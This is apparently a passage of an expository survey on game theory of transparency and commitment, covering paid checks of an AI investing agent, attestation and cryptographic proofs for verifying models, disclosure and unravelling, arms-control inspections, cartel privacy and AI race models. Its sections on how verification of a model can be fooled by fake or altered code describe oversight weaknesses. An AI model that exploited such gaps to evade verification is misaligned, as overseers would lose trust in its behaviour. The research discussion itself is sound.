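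These conditions concern players' beliefs, which may be wrong. Capraro and Halpern suggest that people cooperate in anonymous experiments because they are used to others noticing their intentions, and they cite evidence that liars overestimate how easily others can detect their lies. Cooperation based on such a mistake may stop once the players discover that others can't see their plans.

### Paying to check

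Finding out exactly what a partner will do may not be worth the cost. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) describes a game in which Alice has $100,000 in savings and a company offers her an AI assistant to invest it. If the company has set the AI to cooperate, they share a profit of $50,000. If it has set the AI to defect, the company takes everything. For $7,000, Alice can hire a programmer to run the AI in isolation and see whether it will cooperate. She then trusts the company only if it does. The table gives the payoffs in thousands of dollars, with Alice's first.

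| | AI cooperates | AI defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice trusts blindly** | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| **Alice checks first** | 18, 25 | −7, 0 |
| **Alice walks away** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

If the company is certain to cooperate, the check is a waste of money. But if Alice never checks, the company does better by defecting. In the equilibrium with checks, both therefore randomise:

- The company defects 7% of the time. Blind trust then costs Alice $7,000 on average in stolen savings, the same as the price of a check.
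- Alice checks five times in six. A company that defects gets $150,000 only one time in six, an average of $25,000, which is what it would get by cooperating.

Alice gains $16,250 on average and the company $25,000, whereas without checks Alice would walk away and both would get nothing.

If the check were cheaper, the company would defect less often. Alice wouldn't check more often, because she must still keep the company indifferent between cooperating and defecting. If the check cost $1,000, the company would defect only 1% of the time. If it cost more than $20,000, Alice would do better to walk away.

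In another equilibrium, the company usually defects and Alice walks away without checking. This equilibrium exists however little the check costs, unless somebody pays Alice more to check than it costs her. She might then check carelessly and keep some of the money, as Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues (2024) point out in *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*.

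### When cheap checks help both players

The earlier paper by Kovařík and colleagues proves that checks with a low enough cost can benefit both players when the only obstacle is lack of trust in the player being checked. This condition holds if both players would do better than in any ordinary equilibrium were that player able to visibly commit to a move in advance.

The prisoner's dilemma fails this condition because Row would defect against a Column that was sure to cooperate. Alice's best response to a cooperative company, by contrast, is to trust it.

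Checks can also do harm. In a zero-sum game, they can benefit only the player who makes them. They can even hurt that player, as in this game, where Row can check what Column will do:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **Down** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without checks, Column always does better with Left, so Row plays Down and gets 2. If Column expects Row to check, it can choose Right, knowing that Row will respond with Up. Column then gets 2 instead of 1, and Row gets 1 instead of 2.

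Simulation hurts both players if cooperation depends on a secret. Kovařík and colleagues give the example of two business partners, one of whom protects their joint savings with a password. A partner who could simulate the other's choice of password could steal the money, so the partnership would never begin.

### Checks that reveal only probabilities

In the example with Alice, the check reveals exactly what the AI will do. But if the AI makes a random choice that Alice can't predict, she may learn only the probabilities. Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues show that this can make the check useless.

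In their version, a successful investment pays each side $20,000, and a theft costs Alice $100,000. Once Alice has paid for the check, she will trust any AI that cooperates more than about 83% of the time (100/120), so the company has no reason to offer a more reliable one. But at 83%, Alice expects to gain nothing by trusting the AI and can't recover the cost of the check. She therefore doesn't check, and in the only equilibrium she walks away.

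The check becomes useful again if Alice can choose to trust the company only partly. Suppose partial trust gives each side $10,000 if the AI cooperates and limits the theft to $25,000 if it doesn't, and the AI can't tell which option she has chosen. Alice now prefers full trust only if the AI cooperates at least about 88% (75/85) of the time. The company wants full trust, so it usually offers an AI that is this reliable. Alice then expects to gain about $5,900 before the cost of the check, so a cheap check is worthwhile.

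A limited view can also protect a secret. If the business partner had chosen the password at random, a check that revealed only the probabilities would not help the other partner guess it.

### When the inspected program is not the one that acts

All of these results assume that the program a player inspects is the one that will make the move. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that the other side could supply fake source code or change the code after sharing it.

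To rule this out, Row would need to know that the inspected program is running, that nobody can alter it while it runs, that it produced the move, and that Column can't override that move.

Trusted hardware could provide much of this. It runs a program in a sealed part of the processor that even the machine's owner should be unable to read or alter. *Conditional Recall* requires the hardware to keep data secret, prevent tampering and support remote attestation, which lets an outsider verify cryptographically that particular code is running in a genuine device. The paper also cites attacks that have extracted secrets from such hardware by observing its timing or memory use.

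Attestation typically relies on a digest, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of a file changes. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a scheme in which the hardware computes a digest of the model's weights at startup. The hardware signs the digest together with a fresh number from the verifier, so the owner can't reuse an old statement. Another statement links the output to the model, the inputs and the system prompt (the model's standing instructions). Because the hardware computes the digest only once, it must prevent any later change to the weights.

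A rival can verify claims about a model without seeing its weights. *Attestable Audit* (2026) describes a server whose code is public but whose model is secret. An outsider who checks the code can trust the digest that the server reports for the weights. An auditing program in trusted hardware separately certifies some property of those weights, such as their score on a safety benchmark. *Attestable Audits* (2025), an earlier proposal, links an audit result to each later prompt and response. One of its protocols can audit only a smaller, compressed version of the model, so users must assume that the full model behaves similarly.

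Cryptographic proofs can show that an output came from particular weights, but they require a lot of computation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) reports that existing methods take hundreds of seconds per query for models with billions of parameters. Its method reveals only a small random sample of the steps in the computation, which cuts the time from minutes to milliseconds. This works only if models that behave differently also leave different traces. *Sable* (2026) describes a system that proves the exact output, with proofs of 106 to 477 MiB that take 19 to 56 seconds to check. As built, it works only for models with public weights.

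### What a model's weights reveal

These methods can establish which model acted, but not what it will do next. Someone can read a short program such as DUPOC to see when it will cooperate, but a neural network's weights are a very long list of numbers with no readable rule. Anyone who has the weights can test the model on chosen inputs, but it may behave differently on others. Language models also usually sample their words from a probability distribution, so even a perfect understanding of the weights might reveal only how likely a model is to cooperate.

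The weights are also only part of the program. Kundu and colleagues note that two AI agents are exact copies only if they have the same instructions, numerical precision and surrounding software as well as the same weights. A company could change the model's behaviour with a new prompt without changing the weights.

Neural networks are also poorly suited to taking one another as input. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that when two networks do this, at least one has to process a model with as many parameters as itself, whereas most successful networks are far larger than their inputs. They knew of no general-purpose network that had learned to play this way. Duclaux and colleagues expect that research on the internal computations of neural networks could identify features that let other agents predict a model's behaviour, but their own results apply only to small programs written for the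 purpose.

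## When will a player disclose, and what does disclosure prove?

Players who can read each other's strategies may still not know each other's private facts, such as how much the other would gain by cheating. Two players who each have a T of 2 can cooperate if each convinces the other that its T is 2. But a player with a T of 5 would make the same claim, so the claim alone proves nothing.

Evidence can prove something because not everyone can produce it. *Evidence in Games and Mechanisms* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2025) gives the example of a pianist, who can prove her skill by playing a sonata. Someone who can't play can only bang on the keys, but a pianist could do that too, so banging doesn't prove a lack of skill. A player in a game may therefore be able to prove that it has an ability but not that it lacks one.

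### Why silence can reveal everything

In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed that players may voluntarily disclose all their private facts. Suppose a company is worth 20, 40 or 120, with equal probability. The company knows its value and can prove it at no cost, and investors pay whatever they expect it to be worth.

If no company disclosed its value, investors would pay the average, 60. A company worth 120 would do better to prove it. Investors would then know that a silent company was worth 20 or 40, and would pay 30. A company worth 40 would therefore disclose too. That leaves only companies worth 20, which get 20 whether they disclose or not. Economists call this process unravelling.

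Ben-Porath and colleagues show that every equilibrium ends this way. A company worth 120 must get 120, because if it got less, it could prove its value and get the full amount. The message that earns it 120 must be one that no other company can send, or the others would send it too. The same argument then applies to a company worth 40. Vague claims don't help. If a company proves only that it is worth at least 40, investors assume it is worth exactly 40, because a company worth more would have proved more.

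If rivals always behaved like these companies, a player with little to gain from cheating would prove it, and the others could treat silence as an admission. But unravelling can stop if disclosure isn't free, if some players don't know the evidence exists, or if a better impression doesn't always bring better treatment.

### Costly or missing evidence

Suppose it costs 25 to prove a company's value, perhaps because an auditor must check the accounts. A company worth 120 still discloses and keeps 95. A company worth 40 would keep only 15, which is less than investors would pay for even the worst company, so it stays silent. Investors can't distinguish it from the company worth 20, so they pay the average, 30, for either one. Boyan Jovanovic and Robert Verrecchia studied such costs in the early 1980s.

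In 1985, Ronald Dye added doubt about whether a company has evidence to disclose. Suppose disclosure is free again, but half of all companies have no proof of their value. A silent company may be a good one that can't prove it. If only companies worth 120 disclose when they can, a silent company is worth (20 + 40 + 60)/2.5, or 48, on average. The companies worth 120 count for half in this average because only half of them are silent. A company worth 40 that has proof therefore hides it.

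With these values, a company worth 40 hides its evidence whenever the chance that a company has no evidence is above 25%. If that chance is 10%, the company discloses, but investors still pay 30 for a silent company, so the worst companies gain from investors' uncertainty about whether they have evidence.

Silence can become more damaging over time. Ben-Porath and colleagues describe a model by Hyun Song Shin in which a manager may at any date receive proof that a project has succeeded or failed. The manager reveals successes at once and hides failures. The longer the manager stays silent, the more likely failure seems, so the share price falls.

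A player who chooses which tests to report creates a similar doubt. Suppose a faulty product passes a test 20% of the time. If its maker runs ten independent tests in secret, the chance of at least one pass is 89%, so a single reported pass proves little unless others know how many tests the maker ran. Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, study a sender who announces one experiment publicly and can then run more in private. The sender does worse than it would by committing to a single experiment if the receiver is unsure enough about how many experiments the sender can run and the sender would be tempted to report selectively.

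### When the audience has few options

In the example, investors could raise their price a little whenever their opinion of a company improved. Now suppose they can only buy the company at a fixed price of 50 or refuse. If no company discloses, investors buy, because the average company is worth 60. A company worth 120 would still get only 50 if it proved its value, so it has no reason to disclose. Unravelling is still possible, since investors might refuse to buy any silent company, but it is no longer the only equilibrium.

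*Withholding Verifiable Information*, by Shishkin, Titova and Zhang (2026), gives an example in which quality is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The buyer takes a premium bundle only if she expects quality of at least 3/4. If the seller profits only from the bundle, then in its best equilibrium it proves only that quality is above 1/2. Average quality is then 3/4, so she buys the bundle. In half of these sales, she would have refused the bundle if she had known the true quality.

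In the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, players also have only two options. In the stag hunt, a player will hunt stag only if they are more than 75% sure that their partner is reliable. If 80% of potential partners are reliable, the player will trust a partner who discloses nothing, so reliable partners don't need to prove their reliability and unreliable ones can gain the player's trust by staying silent.

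### When the audience exploits what it learns

Unravelling also depends on the sender benefiting from being known. A buyer who proves to a monopolist exactly how much she would pay can expect a price that leaves her no gain.

Suppose a buyer values a product at 30, 50 or 120, with equal probability, and the seller has no costs. If the buyer proves nothing, the seller charges 120. If she proves only that her value is at most 50, the seller does better by charging 30 and always selling than by charging 50 and selling half the time. A buyer who values the product at 50 then gains 20. But in another equilibrium, the seller assumes the highest value the evidence allows and charges that much, so no buyer gains anything.

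Ali, Kleiner and Zhang (2024) prove in *From Design to Disclosure* that full disclosure, partial disclosure and silence can all occur in equilibrium in a broad class of disclosure games. They assume that senders never gain by revealing everything, that every message has a "worst-case" type whom no other sender of that message would want to be taken for, and that types and payoffs vary smoothly. Equilibrium payoffs can come arbitrarily close to any that the players could get if the sender committed in advance to a rule for releasing information. The theory therefore can't predict how much players will disclose without a further assumption about which equilibrium they reach.

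In a conflict, exploitation can be more direct. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) describes two countries that dispute some territory. Country A proposes a division, and country B accepts it or goes to war. Only B knows whether its army is strong. B's defences also have a weak point in one of two places, and inspectors who assessed the army would discover which. A would launch a sneak attack if it knew the location, but would not risk one on a guess.

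This can lead to war. In an illustrative case, the territory is worth 100 and each side loses 10 by fighting. A strong B wins 60% of the time and expects 50 from war, while a weak B wins 20% of the time and expects 10. If A thinks there is a one in four chance that B is strong, its best offer is 10. A weak B accepts, but a strong B fights, and A then expects only 30. A and a strong B would both prefer a peaceful split that gives B 55 and A 45. B could prove its strength by admitting inspectors, but A would then offer only 50, just enough to avoid war, and attack the weak point. A strong B therefore refuses inspection, and the two sides fight.

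### Disclosing only to those who commit

DiGiovanni and Clifton solve this by making disclosure conditional. They extend the commitment devices of Kalai and colleagues so that each device controls whether its owner's private facts are revealed as well as which action its owner takes. B could use a device that admits inspectors only if A's device commits A to offer 55 to a strong B and to leave the weak point alone. This also raises A's average payoff from 75 to 78.75.

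The general construction works as follows:

1. Each device checks whether the other players have chosen the agreed devices.
2. If they have, all the devices reveal their owners' private facts to one another and carry out the agreed actions.
3. If one player has chosen a different device, the others share their facts among themselves, reveal nothing to that player and punish it.

The devices respond to each other's identity, so none has to wait for another to disclose first. The resulting folk theorem covers every feasible outcome in which each player, knowing only its own private facts, expects at least the payoff it could get if the others punished it and kept their facts secret, and no equilibrium gives a player less than that payoff.

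In 2013, Françoise Forges proved a folk theorem for commitment devices that can't verify private facts. The outcomes it covers must be incentive compatible, meaning that nobody would gain by lying about those facts. In the example, this rules out peace. A weak B would claim to be strong, so any peaceful agreement must give both types the same share. A strong B needs at least 50, which leaves A with at most 50, but A can average 60 by always going to war. With verified disclosure, an agreement can give a strong B 55 and a weak B 10, because a weak B can't pass as strong.

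The theorem assumes that players have readable and binding devices, can prove their private facts, start with the same estimate of how likely each possible fact is, and share a source of random numbers. DiGiovanni and Clifton accept that no current institution or AI system is this transparent or can commit itself this firmly. Players must also settle on the same agreement, and there may be several that each side could call fair.

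DiGiovanni and Clifton adapt Oesterheld's ε-grounded FairBot so that players don't need identical devices. Their program simulates the other players' programs and discloses to those that disclose and cooperate. Like the original, it is slightly exploitable, because it discloses unconditionally with a small probability ε. If ε is 1%, a player can gain at most about 2% of the game's largest payoff by submitting a different program.

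A program's source code may contain the secrets the program is supposed to protect. One remedy would be to put copies of the AI agents in a sealed environment, where they could read each other's full code but report only what each agent had decided to do and disclose. If a copy tried to send anything else, the environment would delete everything inside it.

### Inspections that reveal too much

Governments have had to negotiate over inspections without such devices. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why states seldom agree to limit weapons, although an arms race costs both sides money and may leave neither stronger. They consider the usual answer, fear of secret cheating, incomplete because a state could remove its rival's fear by letting inspectors go anywhere.

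In their model, A offers B concessions if B doesn't arm. In each period, B can secretly pay k to try to acquire new weapons. The attempt succeeds with probability λ, and A then finds out at once. If it fails, monitoring detects it with probability τ. Let D be the value of the deal over and above what both sides would get without it, and let G be how much better off B would be with the weapons than if caught. A deal that relies only on A's own intelligence can hold if

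δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]D ≥ δλG − k.

The left side is the most B can expect to lose by being found out, and the right side is what it expects to gain from the attempt. If δ is 0.95, λ is 0.1, k is 2, D is 20 and G is 100, monitoring must catch at least 33% of failed attempts. If G were 150, it would have to catch at least 61%.

Inspectors can raise τ, but what they see may also help A attack B or win an arms race. An agreement with inspections must therefore be open enough to deter B from cheating, but not so open that A is tempted to exploit what it learns. If A needs more openness than B can safely allow, no agreement is possible. In an appendix, Coe and Vaynman show that similar results hold when both sides can arm.

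In this model, an agreement would always be possible if inspections revealed only whether B was arming, no matter how quickly B could arm or how slowly A could respond. With perfect monitoring, A would learn of any cheating as soon as it began, and both sides would then be in the same military position as if they had never made the agreement.

Coe and Vaynman test the argument on three periods of arms competition:

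- **Iraq, 1990–2003.** Iraq had suspended its programmes to develop weapons of mass destruction by 1996, yet it obstructed inspectors. The office that concealed those programmes also protected Saddam Hussein, and the palaces that inspectors needed to search were where he lived. The United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated the inspection teams.
- **Between the world wars.** The great powers limited large warships without inspections, because spies could easily see ships that took years to build. They reached no agreement on armies or aircraft, which were easier to hide among civilians and commercial planes. Britain opposed inspections because they would reveal how low its stocks of war material had fallen, and France might then doubt its promise of protection.
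- **The Cold War.** Talks on a freeze of missile numbers failed in 1964. The later SALT I talks succeeded after satellites had made it possible to count missile silos from space.

American officials reasoned about Iraq like Grossman and Milgrom's investors. They assumed that a country with nothing to hide would allow inspections, so they took obstruction as evidence of weapons. They were wrong because Iraq had another reason to refuse, which was that disclosure would expose it to attack. When a player faces that risk, its silence is weak evidence of guilt.

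Coe and Vaynman go further and claim that without this trade-off Iraq would have accepted full inspections and there would have been no war. That is harder to establish, because Iraq planned to resume its programmes once sanctions ended, and inspectors would have had to stay indefinitely. Their evidence also comes largely from what officials said at the time, and officials may exaggerate security risks. Soviet leaders, for example, eventually concluded that their military had objected to inspections more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect security.

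### Checks that reveal only compliance

These cases suggest designing inspections that reveal less. The best example is the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up a class of land-based missiles. Satellites couldn't track the mobile launchers, so in the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere". The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually realised they couldn't accept such inspections of their own sites either.

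In the second round of talks, the United States proposed access to only one missile factory. A sensor would show whether each missile leaving the factory was the banned type, without revealing the design of the permitted missiles also made there. American officials knew that the Soviet Union could still hide some violations, but they judged the check good enough to deter significant cheating. The 2015 agreement on Iran's nuclear programme was a similar compromise. It provided for extensive monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants, but no monitoring of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives.

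Narrow checks don't always remove the trade-off. The inspected side must trust that the sensor records nothing beyond what the check requires, and the inspecting side must trust that nobody has tampered with it. A neutral inspector who reports only whether a state is complying raises the same problem, because either side may suspect bias or infiltration. Narrow checks also require something distinctive to look for, such as the size of a missile, so they are harder to design for activities that are small, easy to move or almost identical to civilian work.

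### Earning trust by taking a risk

Inspectors can count a government's missiles, but they can't directly observe whether it wants peace. The government may be able to show that it does by taking a risk that an aggressive government wouldn't take, such as cutting its forces. *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd, 2000) argues that reassurance is possible if trustworthy players are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation.

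*Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, by Yoder and Haynes (2020), sets out a version of Kydd's model with these payoffs:

| | Trustworthy player | Untrustworthy player |
|---|---|---|
| T: defects against a cooperator | 1 | 2 |
| R: both cooperate | 2 | 1 |
| P: both defect | 0 | 0 |
| S: cooperates with a defector | −1 | −1 |

Trustworthy players have stag hunt preferences, and untrustworthy players have prisoner's dilemma preferences. In the running example, both players are untrustworthy in this sense, so neither has good intentions to reveal.

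Each player knows its own type and believes that the other is trustworthy with probability t. In a single round, a trustworthy player cooperates only if t is at least 1/2. Kydd adds an earlier round with the same payoffs multiplied by α, so that the players can test each other at lower stakes. Trustworthy players build trust by cooperating in this round, while untrustworthy ones defect. Players then cooperate in the main round only if both cooperated in the earlier one.

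An untrustworthy player that defects at once gets 2αt on average. If it pretends to be trustworthy, it gets α(2t − 1) in the first round but can exploit a trustworthy partner in the second round, which adds 2t. It therefore defects at once if α ≥ 2t.

A trustworthy player gets α(3t − 1) + 2t by cooperating. If it defects, it gets αt and loses the chance to cooperate later. It therefore cooperates if α(1 − 2t) ≤ 2t. The table shows the values of α that satisfy both conditions.

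| Chance that the other player is trustworthy (t) | Lowest α | Highest α |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| 10% | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 20% | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| 30% | 0.60 | 1.50 |

If the stakes are too low, untrustworthy players will also cooperate to deceive their partners, so cooperation proves little. If the stakes are too high, trustworthy players won't risk cooperating. Offensive realists, who think that states must assume the worst about each other, argue that stakes rarely fall between these extremes. In Kydd's model, a suitable range of stakes always exists, however little the players trust each other, but in this example it becomes very narrow when trust is low. The players would need to know t and the payoffs accurately to find it.

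Permanent defection is also an equilibrium at every level of trust. Kydd sets it aside, arguing that players who trust each other enough would not choose it. When Yoder and Haynes tested the model in the lab, intermediate stakes did work best, but people cooperated much less than the model predicts. Low initial trust also made reassurance harder, and players still had considerable doubt about their partners after even the most credible signals.

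## When does more transparency make cooperation harder?

Inspections can expose the inspected side to attack, but more information can also undermine cooperation when nobody fears an attack. Kandori's theorem shows that a better public signal never makes cooperation harder, but it doesn't cover information that reaches only some players, arrives sooner, or concerns a rival's capabilities or commitments.

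### Information that helps a cheat

Members of a cartel watch one another's prices to catch cheats, but a member can also use those prices to see where cheating would pay best. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2018), in *Maintaining Privacy in Cartels*, introduce the idea with two sellers who each bring a cart of ice cream or umbrellas to a park. Ice cream sells on sunny days and umbrellas on rainy ones. If neither seller knows the weather, one can bring ice cream and the other umbrellas, and each has the customers to itself about half the time. If both know the forecast, they bring the same good and compete.

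In their main model, information about actions has a similar effect. Each firm has a home market, which it can supply more cheaply than its rivals. The firms earn most in total if each charges the monopoly price at home and stays out of the other markets. Demand changes over time, and each firm bases its price on recent demand at home. A rival that sees a firm's past prices and sales can therefore predict the firm's next price and slightly undercut it.

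One of their examples shows how much an intruder gains from knowing the home firm's price. The home firm will charge 1.95 if demand was high in the last period and 1.55 if it was low, which are equally likely. The intruder's costs are 1 per unit. If it doesn't know which price to expect, it does best to charge just under 1.55, which wins the market either way and earns about 1.07 on average. If it knows, it can charge just under 1.95 when demand was high, and its average gain rises to 1.35. (These figures assume a 90% chance that demand stays the same from one period to the next.) The punishment for entering is no harsher, so the firms must be more patient to resist the larger gain.

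The theorem assumes that firms always notice when a rival enters their home market, know one another's costs and can set the best home price without knowing about conditions elsewhere. Firms can then use extra information about rivals only to plan a deviation. If firms sometimes miss a rival's entry, more information also helps them catch cheats, and an intermediate amount may be best. In other work, Sugaya and Wolitzky found conditions under which perfect monitoring is best for a cartel, for example when firms compete on quantity and demand is linear.

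Some real cartels have hidden information from their own members. Producers of isostatic graphite passed around a calculator and each secretly entered its sales, so they all learned the total but not one another's shares. Members of cartels in plasterboard and copper tubes reported their sales to an intermediary that returned only totals. Sugaya and Wolitzky found only weak statistical evidence that cartels that divided up markets were more likely to share data in this way. *The Value of Privacy in Cartels* (Kawai, Nakabayashi and Ortner, 2026) describes a group of bidders who, when they feared defection, hid the planned winning bid from the designated losers. A designated loser who wanted to cheat then had to guess how low to bid and might still lose the auction.

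The best reply to this argument is that detecting a breach doesn't require revealing everything. The firms in the model need to know whether anyone has entered their market, but not what everyone charges elsewhere. A check that reveals only whether a party is complying, like the missile sensor in the INF Treaty, gives a potential cheat little help.

### Reports that arrive too soon

Releasing information about actions sooner can also make cooperation harder. Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce (1991), in *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships*, studied partners who share a noisy signal of how they have behaved. They found that more patience always makes more cooperation possible, but that once the partners are patient enough, releasing the signal sooner reduces how much they can cooperate.

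The alarm described earlier goes off after half of all defections and in 5% of the rounds in which both players cooperate. With immediate reports, players who punish each other jointly can average at most 2.78. If someone instead withholds the reports and releases them every two rounds, the players punish only if the alarm went off both times, which happens once in 400 pairs of rounds if both cooperate. A single defection makes this ten times as likely. At δ = 0.99, the players can deter defection by responding to 48% of double alarms with permanent defection, and each then averages about 2.89, which halves the loss from false alarms.

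The scheme would fail if the players saw the first report immediately. If the first round produced no alarm, they would know that a double alarm was no longer possible, and both could safely defect in the second.

However, a punishment that happens so rarely must be severe. At δ = 0.9, even permanent defection after every double alarm would be too weak to deter cheating, and the players need a δ of about 0.98. The delay doesn't help if each player has its own alarm and pays a fine when it goes off, because fines already avoid the waste. The delay would also help a cheat who could gain a lasting advantage within two rounds.

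### Knowing who is ahead

Information about capability raises a different problem, because it shows a player how much it could gain by taking a risk. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model a race to build a powerful AI. With two teams, it works as follows:

1. Each team has a capability x, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1.
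2. The team with the higher score, x − s, wins the race.
3. The winner's AI is safe with probability s. Otherwise it causes a disaster for both teams.
4. A team gets 1 if its own AI is safe, 0 after a disaster and 1 − e if its rival's AI is safe. The number e measures the enmity between the teams.

If neither team knows even its own capability, both choose a safety level of µ/(2e), capped at 1. If each team knows only its own capability, x, it chooses a safety level of x/(1 + e), also capped at 1, so weaker teams take the most risk.

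If both capabilities are public, the gap between them, Δ, determines how safe the leader can be and still win. To overtake a leader with safety s, the other team would need a safety level below s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − e)s, where e is the enmity between the teams. The leader can therefore prevent a challenge by setting s at Δ/e. With an enmity of 1, a gap of 1 allows complete safety, but a gap of 0.1 leaves a 90% risk of disaster.

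The table gives the average risk of disaster for two combinations of enmity and µ. The higher µ is, the more capability matters compared with cutting corners.

| | Neither capability known | Each team knows its own | Both capabilities public |
|---|---|---|---|
| e = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| e = 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Armstrong and colleagues summarise their result as showing that danger rises with information, though they acknowledge that their formulas don't always support this. Complete ignorance is always safest, but a team can hardly choose not to know its own capability. So the practical choice is usually between private and public information, and public information is safer in the second row.

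In this model, the team with the higher score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck. Its decisiveness parameter, m, determines how much a lead matters. A team whose score is 0.2 higher wins 55% of the time if m is 1, 73% if m is 5 and 98% if m is 20. In the paper's main example, with an enmity of 0.9 and a µ of 1.44, public information is safer than private information if m is below 6 and riskier if m is above 6. When luck plays a large part, a team that learns its rival is close gains little by cutting corners on safety.

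Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with the Cold War. In 1957 Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. By 1961, when the Americans learned the truth, the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. By 1965 the United States had more than 1,000. Accurate information might have prevented some of this build-up. But the launch of Sputnik gave the United States accurate information about a close rival, and the Americans sped up their own satellite programme.

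These cases illustrate the model but don't test it. They show states building faster, but not that those states accepted a higher risk of an accident.

### When a leader can afford to wait

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that information about capability can make a race less intense. Suppose deploying an AI costs 10, it has a 50% chance of being safe, and a catastrophe would cost each player 100. The first to deploy takes the whole prize. A player with no rival would deploy only if the prize exceeded 120. But a player that expects its rival to deploy immediately faces the same risk of catastrophe either way, so deploying first is better whenever the prize exceeds 20. With a prize between 20 and 120, players race to deploy even though they expect a loss.

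If reliable monitoring shows that the rival will be unable to deploy for a long time, the leader can wait until safety research has improved the odds. But Tan also predicts that a laggard who learns that the leader is about to deploy will release an unsafe system first. Sharing the prize would weaken the incentive to deploy first, and an equal split would remove it.

Tan argues for both effects of monitoring in words and doesn't derive them from the equations. The argument for the first is convincing, because the equations assume that the rival will deploy if the player doesn't, and monitoring can show that this is false. The second effect depends on how much time remains and whether the laggard has anything to deploy.

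The arguments for and against revealing capability are largely compatible, because the effect depends on what the players learn, which they can't know in advance. Learning that a rival is far behind reduces the pressure to take risks, while learning that it is close can increase that pressure, especially if a small lead decides the race.

It also matters whether developers can respond to each other. In *Racing to the Precipice*, each team chooses its safety level once, so no team can respond to what the others do. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. Disaster can strike only while the more advanced firm is ahead of what safety research can handle. If the risk is high enough, an equilibrium exists in which the firms advance only as fast as safety research does. This restraint is harder to sustain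 if new capabilities stay hidden until a firm deploys them, because a firm can then build a larger lead before its rival responds.

In this model, a firm's capability is the sum of its past speeds, so revealing it also reveals the firm's past actions. Revealing capability is therefore useful in a continuing race, but with one move left it shows only whether a gamble might be worthwhile.

### Waiting for the other to stop first

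Better information about actions can also create a problem. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) consider two firms, each developing a technology until it chooses to stop for good. Further development by the more advanced firm risks a disaster that would end both firms' profits. Once both have stopped, the risk disappears and they keep earning money from what they have built.

If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, then in every equilibrium both stop by the first point at which the risk outweighs the gain from advancing further against a rival that has stood still. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will notice and will then prefer to stop too.

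If a firm learns only after a delay that its rival has stopped, the firm that stops first falls behind, and its rival's continued progress still puts both at risk. With a long enough average delay, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. Faster detection eliminates this equilibrium, but each firm is then tempted to wait until it has confirmed that the other has stopped. If the delay is short, this waiting adds only a little development.

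The temptation is more serious if each firm suspects that its rival may be a type that never stops. At intermediate levels of trust, there may be an equilibrium in which both firms stop immediately. Faster detection can destroy this equilibrium because a firm then loses little by waiting for confirmation, but even faster detection can restore it. The best solution is therefore to speed up detection further, though an improvement that doesn't go far enough could do harm.

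### Racing to commit

Visible commitments create another kind of race. In the running example, Row could visibly bind itself to defect unless Column accepts the lopsided split described earlier, worth 4 to Row and 1.5 to Column. Column would get 1 if it refused, so it accepts. But Column could do the same to Row, so each wants to commit first. If they commit at the same moment, neither can give way and both get 1.

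| | Column waits | Column commits |
|---|---|---|
| **Row waits** | 3, 3 | 1.5, 4 |
| **Row commits** | 4, 1.5 | 1, 1 |

In the symmetric equilibrium, each player commits two thirds of the time, so their demands clash in four out of nine encounters. Each player's average payoff is 2 instead of 3.

Daniel Kokotajlo described this as the "commitment races problem" in a 2019 forum essay. Once a player learns that its rival has committed to a demand, it does best to give in. It may therefore want to commit before it learns anything about the rival or thinks carefully about what it is committing to. A player who is good at reading others may even be at a disadvantage, because it sees the rival's demand and yields.

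The argument holds only if commitments are visible, quick to make and almost impossible to undo. Few human commitments meet all three conditions, but the programs in program games do. Researchers have suggested several remedies.

One way to stop players from rushing to commit first is to have both submit conditional programs at the same time, as in the commitment games of Kalai and colleagues. Neither player then gains from being faster, but the two programs can still make incompatible demands, so this doesn't settle how to divide the gains.

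Another option is to refuse unfair demands just often enough to make them unprofitable, as Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in a 2013 forum essay. Suppose Column accepts the lopsided split only 60% of the time. Row then averages 2.8 by demanding it, less than the 3 it gets from equal cooperation. If Row makes the demand anyway, Column averages 1.3, compared with the 1.5 it would get by always accepting. Two players with this policy never clash if they agree on what is fair. But the policy deters Row only if Row knows about it before committing, so Column still has to act early.

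Players could also make clashes less harmful. If they agree to cooperate in a fifth of the encounters in which their demands clash, the payoff from a clash rises from 1 to 1.4. But commitment is now less risky, so each player commits 91% of the time and the average payoff falls from 2 to about 1.64. In 2022, Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proposed avoiding this with what they call a safe Pareto improvement. Each player delegates the bargaining to a representative with instructions to behave as if a clash still paid 1. The representatives clash no more often than before but lose less when they do, so the average rises to about 2.18. This requires each player to be able to verify the other's instructions.

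### Cooperation at other people's expense

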